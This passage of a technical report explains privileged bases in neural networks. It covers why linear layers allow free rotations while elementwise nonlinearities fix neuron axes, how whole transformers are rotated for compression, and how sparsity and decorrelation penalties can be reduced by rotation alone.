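# Privileged bases and why neuron-level sparsity penalties can be defeated by rotation

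## What is a privileged basis, and which parts of a transformer have one?

Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers called the activation vector. Each number gives the vector's position along one axis, and the axes together form a basis. A basis is privileged if some part of the network's architecture or training treats it differently from a rotated copy of the same axes. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer trained networks into something a person can follow. Whether a layer has a privileged basis determines whether a single entry of its activation vector is worth studying on its own. It also determines what researchers learn from training a network with a sparsity penalty, an extra term in the training objective that grows as more entries become active.

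Suppose a layer has two coordinates and represents one property of the input, present with strength 1. It can store the property as (1, 0) or as (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length but is rotated by 45 degrees. If the next layer multiplies the two entries by the weights (3, 0) and adds the results, the first vector gives 3. If the weights are also rotated by 45 degrees, to (2.12, 2.12), the second vector gives 3 as well. But the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the activations, is 1 for the first vector and 1.41 for the second. A training run that moved from the second version to the first would therefore reduce the penalty by 29% without changing what the network computes.

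The example depends on the maps on either side of the two coordinates being linear (matrix multiplication and addition). The equivalence generally breaks if a function acts on each coordinate separately, as ReLU does when it replaces negative numbers with zero.

### Features, neurons and superposition

Here, "rotation" means any change of basis that preserves lengths and angles, including reflections. A rotation is free if we can adjust the weights on either side of it to keep the network's function unchanged, as with the 45-degree turn above.

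A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. The term is surprisingly hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They use the third, and admit that it is slightly circular. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) rejects the first because it includes every mixture, so a detector for "car or cat" would count as a feature just as much as a detector for cars. This objection matters here because a rotation produces mixtures. Every direction in the space is a function of the input, so the first definition would count them all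 as features, even though only a few are meaningful.

A neuron is a coordinate to which the network applies an elementwise nonlinearity, a function like ReLU that acts on each entry separately. Many writers call any coordinate a neuron, but this report uses the narrower definition to keep the argument clear. A feature is axis-aligned if its direction lies along one coordinate axis, so that a single entry of the vector represents it.

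Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The best-known older example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are in current models. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in October 2026 that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *I Can See Everything*, 2026). A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural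 Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

A neuron can be polysemantic only because the features sit at an angle to the axes. For example, two features in the two-coordinate layer could lie along the diagonals, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The layer has room for both, and they are at right angles to each other, but each coordinate responds to both. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes each coordinate respond to only one feature.

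Rotation cannot remove superposition, in which a network represents more features than the space has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, because one active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours. Interference does little harm if features are rarely active together. High-dimensional spaces can also hold many features with little overlap, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. Polysemantic neurons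 have been observed, and superposition is a hypothesis about their cause.

Olah explains why one feature per neuron is desirable by comparing a neural network to a computer program. A line of code such as "y = x + 5" is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. In a network, the weights are the instructions and the activations are the variables, so understanding a weight requires knowing what the activations at its two ends represent. Most bytes in a computer's memory represent a single thing, partly because processors have instructions that operate on whole bytes. Olah thinks activation functions often align features with neurons in a similar way, because they operate on whole neurons.

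Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, point out that the volume of an activation space grows exponentially with its dimension, so nobody can study it region by region. If the space breaks up into N features that can be understood separately, researchers only have to understand N things. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues hope that a complete list of features would also help with safety by letting researchers argue that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. With one feature per neuron, a list of the neurons would also be a complete list of the features.

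### The penalties and what researchers hoped for from them

The most literal measure of sparsity is L0, the count of nonzero entries, which is 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (0.71, 0.71). L0 is awkward as a training target because a small change in an activation usually leaves the count unchanged, so gradient descent (the procedure that improves the weights in small steps) has no slope to follow. The usual substitute is L1, which shrinks steadily as an activation shrinks and tends to drive weak activations to zero.

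Researchers hoped that L1 would produce networks without superposition. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that an L1 term on the hidden activations does remove superposition but worsens performance on the task. They interpret the term as removing features that fall below some threshold of importance, especially features that are not axis-aligned. They also mention two ways to give a toy model a privileged basis, an L1 term and an activation function. The L1 penalty treats the axes differently from their rotations, so training with it can align activations with axes that previously had no meaning, whether or not the aligned activations represent features.

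Bricken and colleagues applied the L1 penalty to the feature activations of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than to the language model's own neurons. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites activations as a sparse combination of many learned directions. The language model they studied had 512 neurons in its hidden layer, and their autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 learned features.

L2 is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries (training code often uses the square). Rotating a vector doesn't change its L2, so (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have an L2 of 1. Penalizing L2 keeps activations from growing too large. L2 can also measure how far a reconstruction is from the original, which is how Bricken and colleagues used it. Because it doesn't depend on direction, L2 is of little use by itself for separating features.

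A decorrelation penalty penalizes correlation between the activations of different coordinates across many inputs. A common form sums the squared covariances of every pair of coordinates. If the strength s of the single feature varies from input to input, storing it as (s, 0) produces no covariance between the two coordinates, while storing it as (0.71s, 0.71s) gives them a correlation of 1. The penalty's motivation goes back to research on disentanglement, which means learning representations whose separate coordinates track separate causes of variation in the data. Researchers hoped that coordinates that don't duplicate each other would come to represent different things.

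L0, L1 and decorrelation all distinguish the two versions of the layer, even though the versions compute the same function.

### Where the phrase comes from

The AI company Anthropic brought the phrase "privileged basis" into interpretability. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines a basis as privileged when some aspect of the architecture "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions", and gives ReLU as the example.

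Six months later, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage et al.) emphasized symmetry. It starts with a representation that has only linear operations around it, such as a word embedding (a vector that represents a word). Multiplying the incoming weights by an invertible matrix M and the outgoing weights by its inverse changes the activations but not the final output. Such a space has no special axes, so researchers have to find meaningful directions some other way, for instance by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman". A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately breaks the symmetry because it singles out the axes along which it acts.

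The two definitions usually agree, but not always. LayerNorm, a common rescaling step in transformers, subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry. This singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which a general rotation would move, but it doesn't encourage features to align with coordinate axes. The symmetry definition is more useful for judging penalties because anyone can check it by rotating the activations, adjusting the weights, and comparing the outputs.

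Both 2022 papers warn that a privileged basis makes axis-aligned features plausible but does not guarantee them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis a minimal condition for the question of whether a neuron is interpretable "to even make sense". The benefit of representing more features can outweigh the incentive to align them with the axes, and in their experiments it often did once features became rare enough.

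The phrase has since been used more broadly. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied it to an effect not predicted from the architecture, which they tentatively attributed to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. A usable definition therefore has to mention training as well as architecture. Engineering papers have also used the phrase, including *AERO* (2024), which is about running language models over private data.

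### A transformer, space by space

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, the token embedding. This embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every later layer reads from and adds to. The coordinates of the residual stream are called channels rather than neurons because no elementwise nonlinearity acts on them. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately, through a wide hidden layer with a nonlinearity. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

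| Space | What acts on it | Privileged basis by design? |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | Table lookup in, linear maps out | No |
| Residual stream | Linear maps, with a normalization before each read | No, apart from small effects of some normalizations |
| Queries and keys | Linear maps in, dot products out | No, though rotary position codes fix certain planes |
| Values | Linear maps in and out | No |
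| MLP hidden layer | Elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU or GELU | Yes |
| Attention pattern | One entry per token position | Yes |
| Input tokens and logits | One entry per item of the vocabulary | Yes |

The last two rows are easy cases because each logit belongs to a particular token and each entry in an attention pattern belongs to a particular position in the text. Rotating those axes would mix the values for different tokens or positions. In their 2021 inventory, Elhage and colleagues mark logits, attention patterns and MLP activations as privileged, and the rest as not privileged.

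The residual stream has drawn the most attention. Each layer reads it through one matrix and writes to it through another, so those matrices can absorb a rotation of the stream. *ARO* (2026) notes that the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must all share the same rotation. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) identifies the normalization before each read as the only obstruction. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, a quantity that rotation doesn't change. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each channel by its own learned gain, which does depend on the axes, but one can move the gains into the next weight matrix before rotating.

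Engineers rotate the residual stream of working models to make the models easier to store in low-precision numbers. *GLF-Q* (2026) lists which weights in a vision transformer must absorb the rotation for the outputs to stay the same. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a rotated copy of a language model gives identical outputs on every input. This matters to anyone trying to find out whether one model is a disguised copy of another.

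The "No" in the table describes the residual stream's design, and a trained model can depart from it. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) restates the standard view and lists what can tie the stream to its axes: per-channel gains, an unembedding matrix frozen by the experimenter, and the optimizer Adam, whose updates depend on the axes. In trained models, some channels have values up to 20 times larger than the others.

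The stream also has few channels for the number of neurons writing to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as there are channels to carry their outputs. Superposition should therefore be especially strong in the stream, and even the best rotation would probably leave most features off the axes.

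Each position in an attention layer produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys by dot product, which depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so applying the same rotation to both doesn't change the result. Many current models also use rotary position codes, which rotate pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. These codes fix the plane that each pair spans, but the two axes within each plane can still be rotated. Values can also be rotated, because the layer takes a weighted average of them across positions and multiplies it by a matrix. Averaging rotated vectors gives the rotated average, and the matrix can undo the rotation.

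The MLP hidden layer is the only place in the table where the axes are privileged but have no names in advance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the directions an SAE learns, which has revived interest in interpreting neurons directly. The neuron axes are privileged only because of the nonlinearity. If a designer removes it, as *AERO* discusses, the hidden layer becomes linear and its activations can be rotated as freely as those of the residual stream.

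## Why do linear maps leave the axes free while elementwise nonlinearities fix them?

A two-layer network with no activation function computes W₂W₁x. The matrix W₁ turns the input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x, and W₂ turns h into the output. Let R be any rotation. Its transpose Rᵀ reverses it, so RᵀR is the identity matrix. Now replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ. The hidden vector becomes Rh, but the output is

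W₂Rᵀ · RW₁x = W₂W₁x

for every input. (If the first layer adds a bias b, the bias becomes Rb.) Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use this example to explain why a single coordinate of a linear network means nothing by itself. For any direction in the hidden space, some rotation puts it on the first axis, and the network still computes the same function.

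The cancellation works for any invertible matrix paired with its inverse, but rotations also preserve the sum of the squared weights. Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that no other invertible matrices do this for every choice of weights. Weight decay, a standard training term, penalizes this sum, so it has the same value for a network and its rotated copy but can differ for a stretched copy.

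Now suppose there is a ReLU between the two layers, and let R be the 45-degree rotation with rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). If h = (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0) without the rotation. With the rotation, Rh is (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and Rᵀ turns it back into (1, −1), so the next layer's second input is −1 instead of 0.

Replacing Rᵀ with another matrix can't repair the damage. For h = (−1, 1), ReLU originally gave (0, 1). The rotated vector is (−1.41, 0), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). But h = (0, 0) also produces (0, 0) in the rotated network. The original network gave different results for these two vectors, and no downstream computation can recover that difference after the rotation and ReLU.

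Brown and colleagues tested whether retraining could compensate for a rotation. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation just before a nonlinearity, froze the rotated layer and retrained everything after it. They repeated this layer by layer. Accuracy fell about as much as when they replaced the frozen layers with random, untrained ones.

### Every coordinatewise nonlinearity breaks the symmetry

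All elementwise nonlinearities fix the axes, not only ReLU. Singh proves that if a function φ acts on each coordinate separately and commutes with every rotation (rotating before φ gives the same result as rotating after it), then φ can only multiply by a constant. Singh proved this to classify optimizers, but the proof doesn't depend on any property of optimizers, so it applies equally to activation functions.

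The proof is short. Rotate the vector (x, 0) by an angle θ. Its first coordinate becomes x cos θ, so commuting with the rotation requires

φ(x cos θ) = φ(x) cos θ − φ(0) sin θ.

A quarter turn of the zero vector gives φ(0) = −φ(0), so φ(0) = 0 and the last term disappears. As θ runs from 0 to 180 degrees, cos θ takes every value from 1 to −1, so multiplying the input by any factor in that range multiplies the output by the same factor. The ratio φ(x)/x is therefore the same for every nonzero x, and the graph of φ is a straight line through the origin. The proof doesn't assume that φ is continuous.

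The result depends on φ being coordinatewise, because some nonlinear functions of a whole vector commute with every rotation. Singh, following earlier work by Villar and colleagues, shows that each of these functions multiplies the vector by a number that depends only on the vector's length. RMSNorm has this form, so it doesn't fix the axes when used inside a transformer.

### What freedom do activation functions leave?

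Singh's proposition requires that rotating the input to the activation function σ rotates its output by the same matrix. In a network, the outgoing weights could compensate even if the output changed by a different matrix. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) allow for this in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. They define the intertwiner group of σ as the set of invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

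*Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) restates a general theorem that if σ is nonlinear and differentiable everywhere except at finitely many points, every such A only reorders the coordinates and multiplies each one by a number, without mixing them. The allowed multipliers depend on σ. The paper applies the theorem to networks that process other networks' weights. *Relative Representations* (2024) lists GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, among the functions the theorem covers.

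| Activation function | Changes to the hidden layer that the weights can absorb |
|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Reordering, and a positive multiplier for each neuron |
| Sigmoid, GELU | Reordering only |
| Powers such as x² or x³ | Reordering, and a nonzero multiplier for each neuron |
| SwiGLU | Reordering, and a nonzero multiplier for each neuron, applied to the ungated branch |

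ReLU allows positive multipliers because ReLU(2x) = 2ReLU(x). Halving a neuron's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights therefore shrinks a penalty on activations without changing the layer's function. GELU is curved near zero, and stretching its input moves the curve, so only a multiplier of 1 works. Rotations preserve lengths, which limits them to multipliers of 1 or −1, and neither ReLU nor GELU allows −1. The only rotations that leave the function of a ReLU or GELU layer unchanged are therefore reorderings, which change the order of the neurons without mixing their activations.

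Godfrey and colleagues also prove a converse for ReLU, that the symmetry group alone determines the axes. This is because the only finite sets of rays that every ReLU symmetry maps onto themselves lie along the coordinate axes. The neuron basis is therefore special even before training. They suggest that this might justify interpreting individual neurons, but only in layers with suitable activation functions.

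Researchers tested the theory on a five-layer image classifier with about 87% accuracy. At a chosen layer, they applied either a random element of the ReLU group or a random rotation, froze the network up to that point, and trained the rest for 50 more epochs. The rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than the ReLU group element did.

SwiGLU needs separate treatment because it has two branches, each of which multiplies the layer's input by its own matrix. The output of one branch goes through SiLU, another smooth variant of ReLU, and is then multiplied entry by entry with the output of the other. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) explains that a rotation can't pass through because SiLU and the multiplication both act on each entry separately. The multiplication would be enough without SiLU. If both branches output (1, 0), their product is (1, 0), with length 1. If both outputs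 are rotated by 45 degrees, the product is (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71, so it can't be a rotation of the original product.

The ungated branch is linear, however, so multiplying any of its entries by a nonzero number and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged. Because that number can be −1, the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation on a given input is arbitrary, although its axis is still fixed.

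### Rotating a whole transformer

The nonlinearities in a transformer sit inside its layers, and a matrix always stands between them and the residual stream. A rotation of the stream therefore never has to pass through them. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that the following changes leave the output of a transformer with RMSNorm the same for any rotation R:

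- Each token embedding e becomes Re.
- Each matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WRᵀ. These are the query, key and value matrices, the first matrices of each MLP, and the unembedding.
- Each matrix W that writes to the stream becomes RW, and its bias b becomes Rb. These are the output matrices of the attention and MLP layers.

Biases on the reading side stay as they are. Each token enters the stream as Re instead of e. RMSNorm divides it by a number that depends only on its length, so the normalized vector is also rotated by R. The reading matrix cancels the rotation (WRᵀR = W), so the layer receives the same numbers as before, and its attention patterns and neuron activations don't change. Where the layer used to write z, it now writes Rz, and the stream becomes Rx + Rz = R(x + z). The same steps repeat at every layer until the unembedding cancels the rotation one last time.

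A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, or about 8.4 million for a stream with 4,096 channels.

#### One rotation for every layer

Every layer must share the same rotation because the skip connection adds the layer's input x to its output z, and Rx + Rz = R(x + z). If the input were rotated by R₁ and the output by R₂, the sum would be R₁x + R₂z, which is generally not a rotated copy of x + z. In a network without skip connections, each linear hidden layer could have its own rotation.

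Engineers sometimes want different rotations anyway. Ashkboos and colleagues found that the activations at different depths were not aligned, so they gave each block its own rotation and inserted the matrix R₂R₁ᵀ into the skip connection to convert from one basis to the next. The weights can't absorb this matrix, so the model has to multiply by it every time it runs. *ReSpinQuant* (2026) replaces it with an approximation whose compute grows in proportion to the width of the stream instead of its square. *ConQuR* (2026) avoids the problem by using one rotation throughout.

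#### Why RMSNorm allows only rotations

In their 2023 paper on the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues argue that you could apply any full-rank linear map to the stream and adjust the other matrices to compensate. This is true of a transformer without normalization, but too broad for one with RMSNorm, because a map that stretches some directions more than others changes the stream vector's length by an amount that depends on the input.

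For example, let M double the first coordinate and leave the second alone. RMSNorm sends (1, 1) to itself, but applying M, then RMSNorm, then the inverse of M gives (0.63, 0.63), which is 63% of the right answer. The same procedure gives 50% of the right answer for (1, 0) and exactly the right answer for (0, 1). A matrix that corrected the last two cases would have to double the first coordinate and leave the second alone, but that would turn (0.63, 0.63) into (1.26, 0.63) instead of (1, 1), so no fixed matrix works for every input. *DOTResize* (2025), a method for merging neurons, handles this by splitting a general invertible matrix into a rotation and a remainder. Only the rotation passes through the normalization, and the remainder is merged into the correction on the other side.

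#### How to handle gains and LayerNorm

RMSNorm's per-channel gains form a diagonal matrix, so one can replace each reading matrix W with W times that matrix and set the gains to 1. This has to happen before the rotation, because a diagonal matrix with unequal entries doesn't commute with rotations.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned offset. The offset only adds a constant to the output of each matrix that reads from the stream, so the bias can absorb it. Subtracting the mean is a linear map, which Ashkboos and colleagues move backwards into the embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream. Each write then has mean zero, so the sum of the writes does too, and the normalization no longer needs to subtract a mean. This reduces LayerNorm to RMSNorm, up to a constant factor.

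Without this conversion, LayerNorm would permit only rotations that keep the line through (1, 1, …, 1) in place, but after it any rotation works. The privileged direction came from how the model was written, since an equivalent model doesn't have it.

### Attention and rotary position codes

The softmax in attention is nonlinear and also fixes axes, but they are axes of token positions. For each query, softmax turns a list of scores, one per position, into weights that add up to 1. Each score is a dot product, which has already summed over the coordinates of the query and key, and each weight multiplies a whole value vector, so softmax never acts on a single coordinate of a query, key or value.

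Attention heads allow more freedom than the residual stream because standard attention has no normalization between the matrices involved. An attention score is qᵀk, so multiplying the query by an invertible matrix U and the key by the transpose of U's inverse leaves the score unchanged. The value and output matrices can be transformed in a similar way with a second matrix. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes the complete symmetry group for almost all weights: two arbitrary invertible matrices for each head, plus reordering of the heads. A rotation can't mix the values of different heads, because each head averages its values with its own attention pattern. Where several heads share one set of values, as in many current models, they must also share its rotation.

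Researchers often compare vectors by the angle between them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a free rotation preserves the angle between two residual stream vectors, but replacing the weights with an equivalent set can change the angle between two queries. The angle between queries therefore isn't a property of the function the model computes.

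Rotary position codes remove most of the freedom to choose axes for queries and keys, because they rotate each pair of coordinates at a different rate as the token's position increases. The score becomes qᵀΘk, where Θ applies the rotations for the distance between the two tokens. The matrix U now cancels only if it commutes with Θ at every distance.

Rotations in the same plane can be applied in either order, so rotating a single pair of coordinates in both queries and keys leaves the attention scores unchanged under rotary position encoding. A rotation that mixes pairs turning at different speeds generally changes the scores. Tran and colleagues show that the only remaining freedom is one rotation and one rescaling per pair. In a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the free rotations from 8,128 parameters to 64, which Bento and Seabra considered too few to be worth using. The encoding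 isn't applied to the values, so they keep all their freedom.

### Rotated models in practice

Engineers now rely on this symmetry to compress trained models. Their work also tests the symmetry at full scale, because any mistake in the derivation would produce a worse model.

SliceGPT rotates the stream so that its axes line up with the directions of greatest variation in the activations, then deletes the channels that vary least. The rotation is lossless, but deleting 25% of the channels raised the perplexity of Llama-2 70B (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) from 3.32 to 4.60. Ashkboos and colleagues found that without the rotation, deleting just a few of the smallest columns raised perplexity into the thousands. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, choose the rotation by taking into account how strongly the output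 depends on each direction. With 30% of the channels deleted, Llama 3.2 3B had a perplexity of 30 with their method and 57 with SliceGPT, compared with 12 for the full model.

Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, relies even more heavily on rotations. Suppose one channel has the value 20 and the others are around 1. Four bits allow 16 levels. Spread evenly from −20 to 20, these levels are almost 3 apart, so the values around 1 round to zero. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) multiplies the residual stream by a Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries all have the same absolute value. It turns (20, 0, 0, 0) into (10, 10, 10, 10), which has the same length and no outlier. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits, Llama-2 70B's perplexity rose by at most 0.47.

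In QuaRot, the weights absorb the rotations of the residual stream and of each head's values, so these rotations add no computation at run time. Rotary position embeddings prevent this for queries and keys, so the model has to rotate both as it runs. The MLP's hidden neurons also have to be rotated at run time, because no change to the incoming weights can produce a rotated version of the nonlinearity's output. Bento and Seabra use a learned rotation there and found that it took 3% to 5% of the MLP's running time.

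Later methods mostly differ in how they pick the rotation. *SpinQuant* (2024) learns it by training, and notes that the full-precision output is the same whichever rotation the training finds. According to *ThinQuant* (2026), QuaRot's fixed rotations are generally the fastest to apply, while SpinQuant's take longer to find but give substantially better models. Rotation also helps small models. In *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026), Shashank reports that ordinary 8-bit rounding broke a translation model with 60 million parameters, and that folding a Hadamard rotation into its weights restored correct output without changing the chip it ran on.

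Rotation is lossless except for rounding error, which can make a rotated model differ very slightly from the original. Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated a trained model with 200 million parameters that used a version of RMSNorm with a single gain. The change in loss was tiny compared with the baseline of 3.02, and much smaller than the difference between training runs with different random seeds.

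Bento and Seabra fine-tuned two copies of Qwen-2.5 0.5B and gave one of them learned rotations. At full precision, both had a perplexity of 9.56 on a short test passage. With weights rounded to 4 bits, the rotated copy had a perplexity of 16.76 and the other had 27.69. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect on the same function depends on the choice of axes.

The rotations came from an extra training term that grows with the largest activations. Bento and Seabra blocked the term's gradient from reaching the model's weights, so it could adjust only the rotations. The term still fell from about 200 to about 100 over 8,192 steps.

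That term rewards spreading activity across many coordinates, but a rotation can also concentrate activity in a few. *La RoSA* (2025) rotates the activations of trained language models so that the model can set many entries to zero and skip the corresponding computation. *TopK-Guided* (2026) also rotates before choosing which entries to drop. In both methods, the rotation itself leaves the output unchanged, and any loss in quality comes from discarding entries.

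## How can a network satisfy a penalty by rotating its activations?

Training with an activation penalty minimizes

task loss + λ · penalty,

where the positive number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Take a trained network and consider every copy of it that a free rotation can produce. All the copies give the same outputs, so they all have the same task loss, and their totals differ only through the penalty. The copy with the lowest penalty therefore has the lowest total. Even a tiny λ is enough, because choosing between the copies involves no trade-off with the task.

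A network's rotated copies all have the same task loss and weight decay, and differ only in their sparsity penalty. A network that minimizes the total loss must therefore have the lowest penalty of all its rotated copies, since otherwise rotating it would lower the total.

Gradient descent can carry out the rotation in small steps. A space with 1,280 coordinates has 818,560 pairs of axes, and small changes to the weights can rotate the activations slightly in the plane of any pair. These rotations don't change the task loss, so gradient descent can use them to reduce the penalty without making the network worse at its task. Reducing the penalty by changing the computation is harder, because in a well-trained network that usually raises the task loss. A smaller penalty weight λ slows the rotation but doesn't change where it ends up.

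The penalty can therefore fall without any change in what the network computes. In Bento and Seabra's Qwen experiment, for example, the penalty fell by half when only the rotations could change in response to it.

How far a rotation can lower the penalty depends on how training happened to orient the axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares separately trained transformers of the same architecture, the largest being the 70-million-parameter Pythia. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed another model's residual stream worse than a constant guess. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of data, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance in Pythia. The fitted rotations looked like uniform random draws. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that similar patterns of tuning recur along individual channels of independently trained models,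 so the orientation may not be completely random. But training without the penalty doesn't select for the rotation that minimizes it, so comparing an unpenalized network directly with a penalized one doesn't separate the effect of rotation from the penalty's other effects.

### The same problem in factor analysis

Psychologists met this problem long before neural networks were common. Factor analysis explains people's answers to many questions by a few hidden factors. A question's loading on a factor measures how strongly the answer depends on that factor. Rotating the factors and the loadings together leaves the fit unchanged, so researchers choose the rotation by a separate criterion. One of the best known, varimax, dates from 1958 and favours loadings that are either large or close to zero.

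*Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (Park, Bak and Oh, 2017) reproduces an example with six survey questions, three about solving engineering problems and three about interest in engineering. Before rotation, the item "Engineering fascinates me" has loadings of 0.67 and 0.63 on the two factors. After rotation, it has loadings of 0.16 and 0.91. Rotation reduces the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all twelve loadings, from 7.28 to 6.14, a 16% fall, without changing the data or the fit. The new factors are also much easier to name.

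According to *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024), varimax rotation "leads to the same loss", yet experts in several fields have found the rotated variables easier to recognize as real factors. A sparsity penalty can replace the separate rotation step. Many penalized methods "automatically rotate the factors" as they fit the model, according to *A Deep Learning Algorithm for High-Dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (2020). Factor analysts find this convenient. It is a problem only if someone concludes from the sparser loadings that the penalty changed the underlying model.

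### L2 favours no axes

L2 is the simplest of the three penalties to analyse. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses the fact that rotating a matrix doesn't change the sum of its squared entries. If each row of the matrix is one token's activation vector, rotation doesn't change the L2 penalty over the entire dataset.

An L2 penalty can still change a network by shrinking the activations or making the network drop a feature that contributes little to the task. But it does not push features toward the axes, and a low L2 penalty is not evidence that any feature lies on an axis.

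### Any network can reach zero on a decorrelation penalty

Let C be the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, so the entry in row i and column j is the covariance of coordinates i and j. The penalty is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. Rotating the activations by R turns C into RCRᵀ. Since C is symmetric, some rotation makes it diagonal, which reduces the penalty to zero.

The axes of that rotation are the principal components. The first is the direction in which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Every network has them, whatever it computes. SliceGPT, by Ashkboos and colleagues, uses almost the same rotation but doesn't subtract the mean activation first, so the average products of different coordinates become zero, rather than their covariances.

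A penalty of zero doesn't mean that the coordinates represent separate features. Suppose a and b are independent features, each with variance 1, and the network stores them as

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2.

The covariance of the two coordinates is half the variance of a minus half the variance of b, which is 0, even though each coordinate is an even mixture of both features. Storing a and b separately also gives a covariance of 0, as does every angle in between, because the covariance matrix is the identity and a rotation doesn't change it. The penalty is therefore zero at every angle and can't distinguish the features from rotated mixtures of them.

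If a has variance 4 and b has variance 1, a 45-degree rotation gives the two neurons a covariance of 1.5. The covariance is zero only when each neuron stores one feature, so in this case the penalty does favour storing the features separately. This works only because the two features are at right angles, and in superposition the full set of features cannot all be at right angles to each other.

When features are not at right angles, decorrelation can make the coordinates harder to read. Suppose both variances are 1 again, with a along (1, 0) and b along (0.71, 0.71). The coordinates are a + 0.71b and 0.71b. The second depends on b alone, but the two coordinates have a covariance of 0.5. Rotating the axes by 22.5 degrees removes the covariance, but the coordinates become 0.92(a + b) and 0.38(b − a), so each now depends on both features.

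#### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

Two coordinates are uncorrelated if they have no linear relationship. They are independent only if knowing one gives no information about the other. In the even mixture above, suppose a and b are both usually zero and rarely active together. If the first coordinate is large, the second is probably just as large in magnitude, with either sign. The positive and negative cases cancel in the covariance, so this relationship does not affect the penalty.

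Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the data's coordinates are as independent as possible. It usually begins by whitening the data, which means rotating to the principal components and rescaling each to variance 1. Any further rotation leaves the coordinates uncorrelated, so ICA uses the shape of the distribution to choose a rotation. *σ-PCA* (2023) describes how this reduces the remaining ambiguity from an arbitrary rotation to the order of the components.

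*A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016) fits principal component analysis and independent component analysis to a dataset in which four components account for all the variation. Both methods allow perfect reconstruction, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either set of components. The survey argues that decorrelation is poorly suited to data whose independent components are sparse.

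*Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) compares the axes that independent component analysis (ICA) and principal component analysis find in word embeddings. Only the ICA axes have recognizable meanings, such as "biology" and "stars". Both sets of axes are uncorrelated, so a decorrelation penalty would give them the same perfect score.

#### One rotation can't decorrelate every layer

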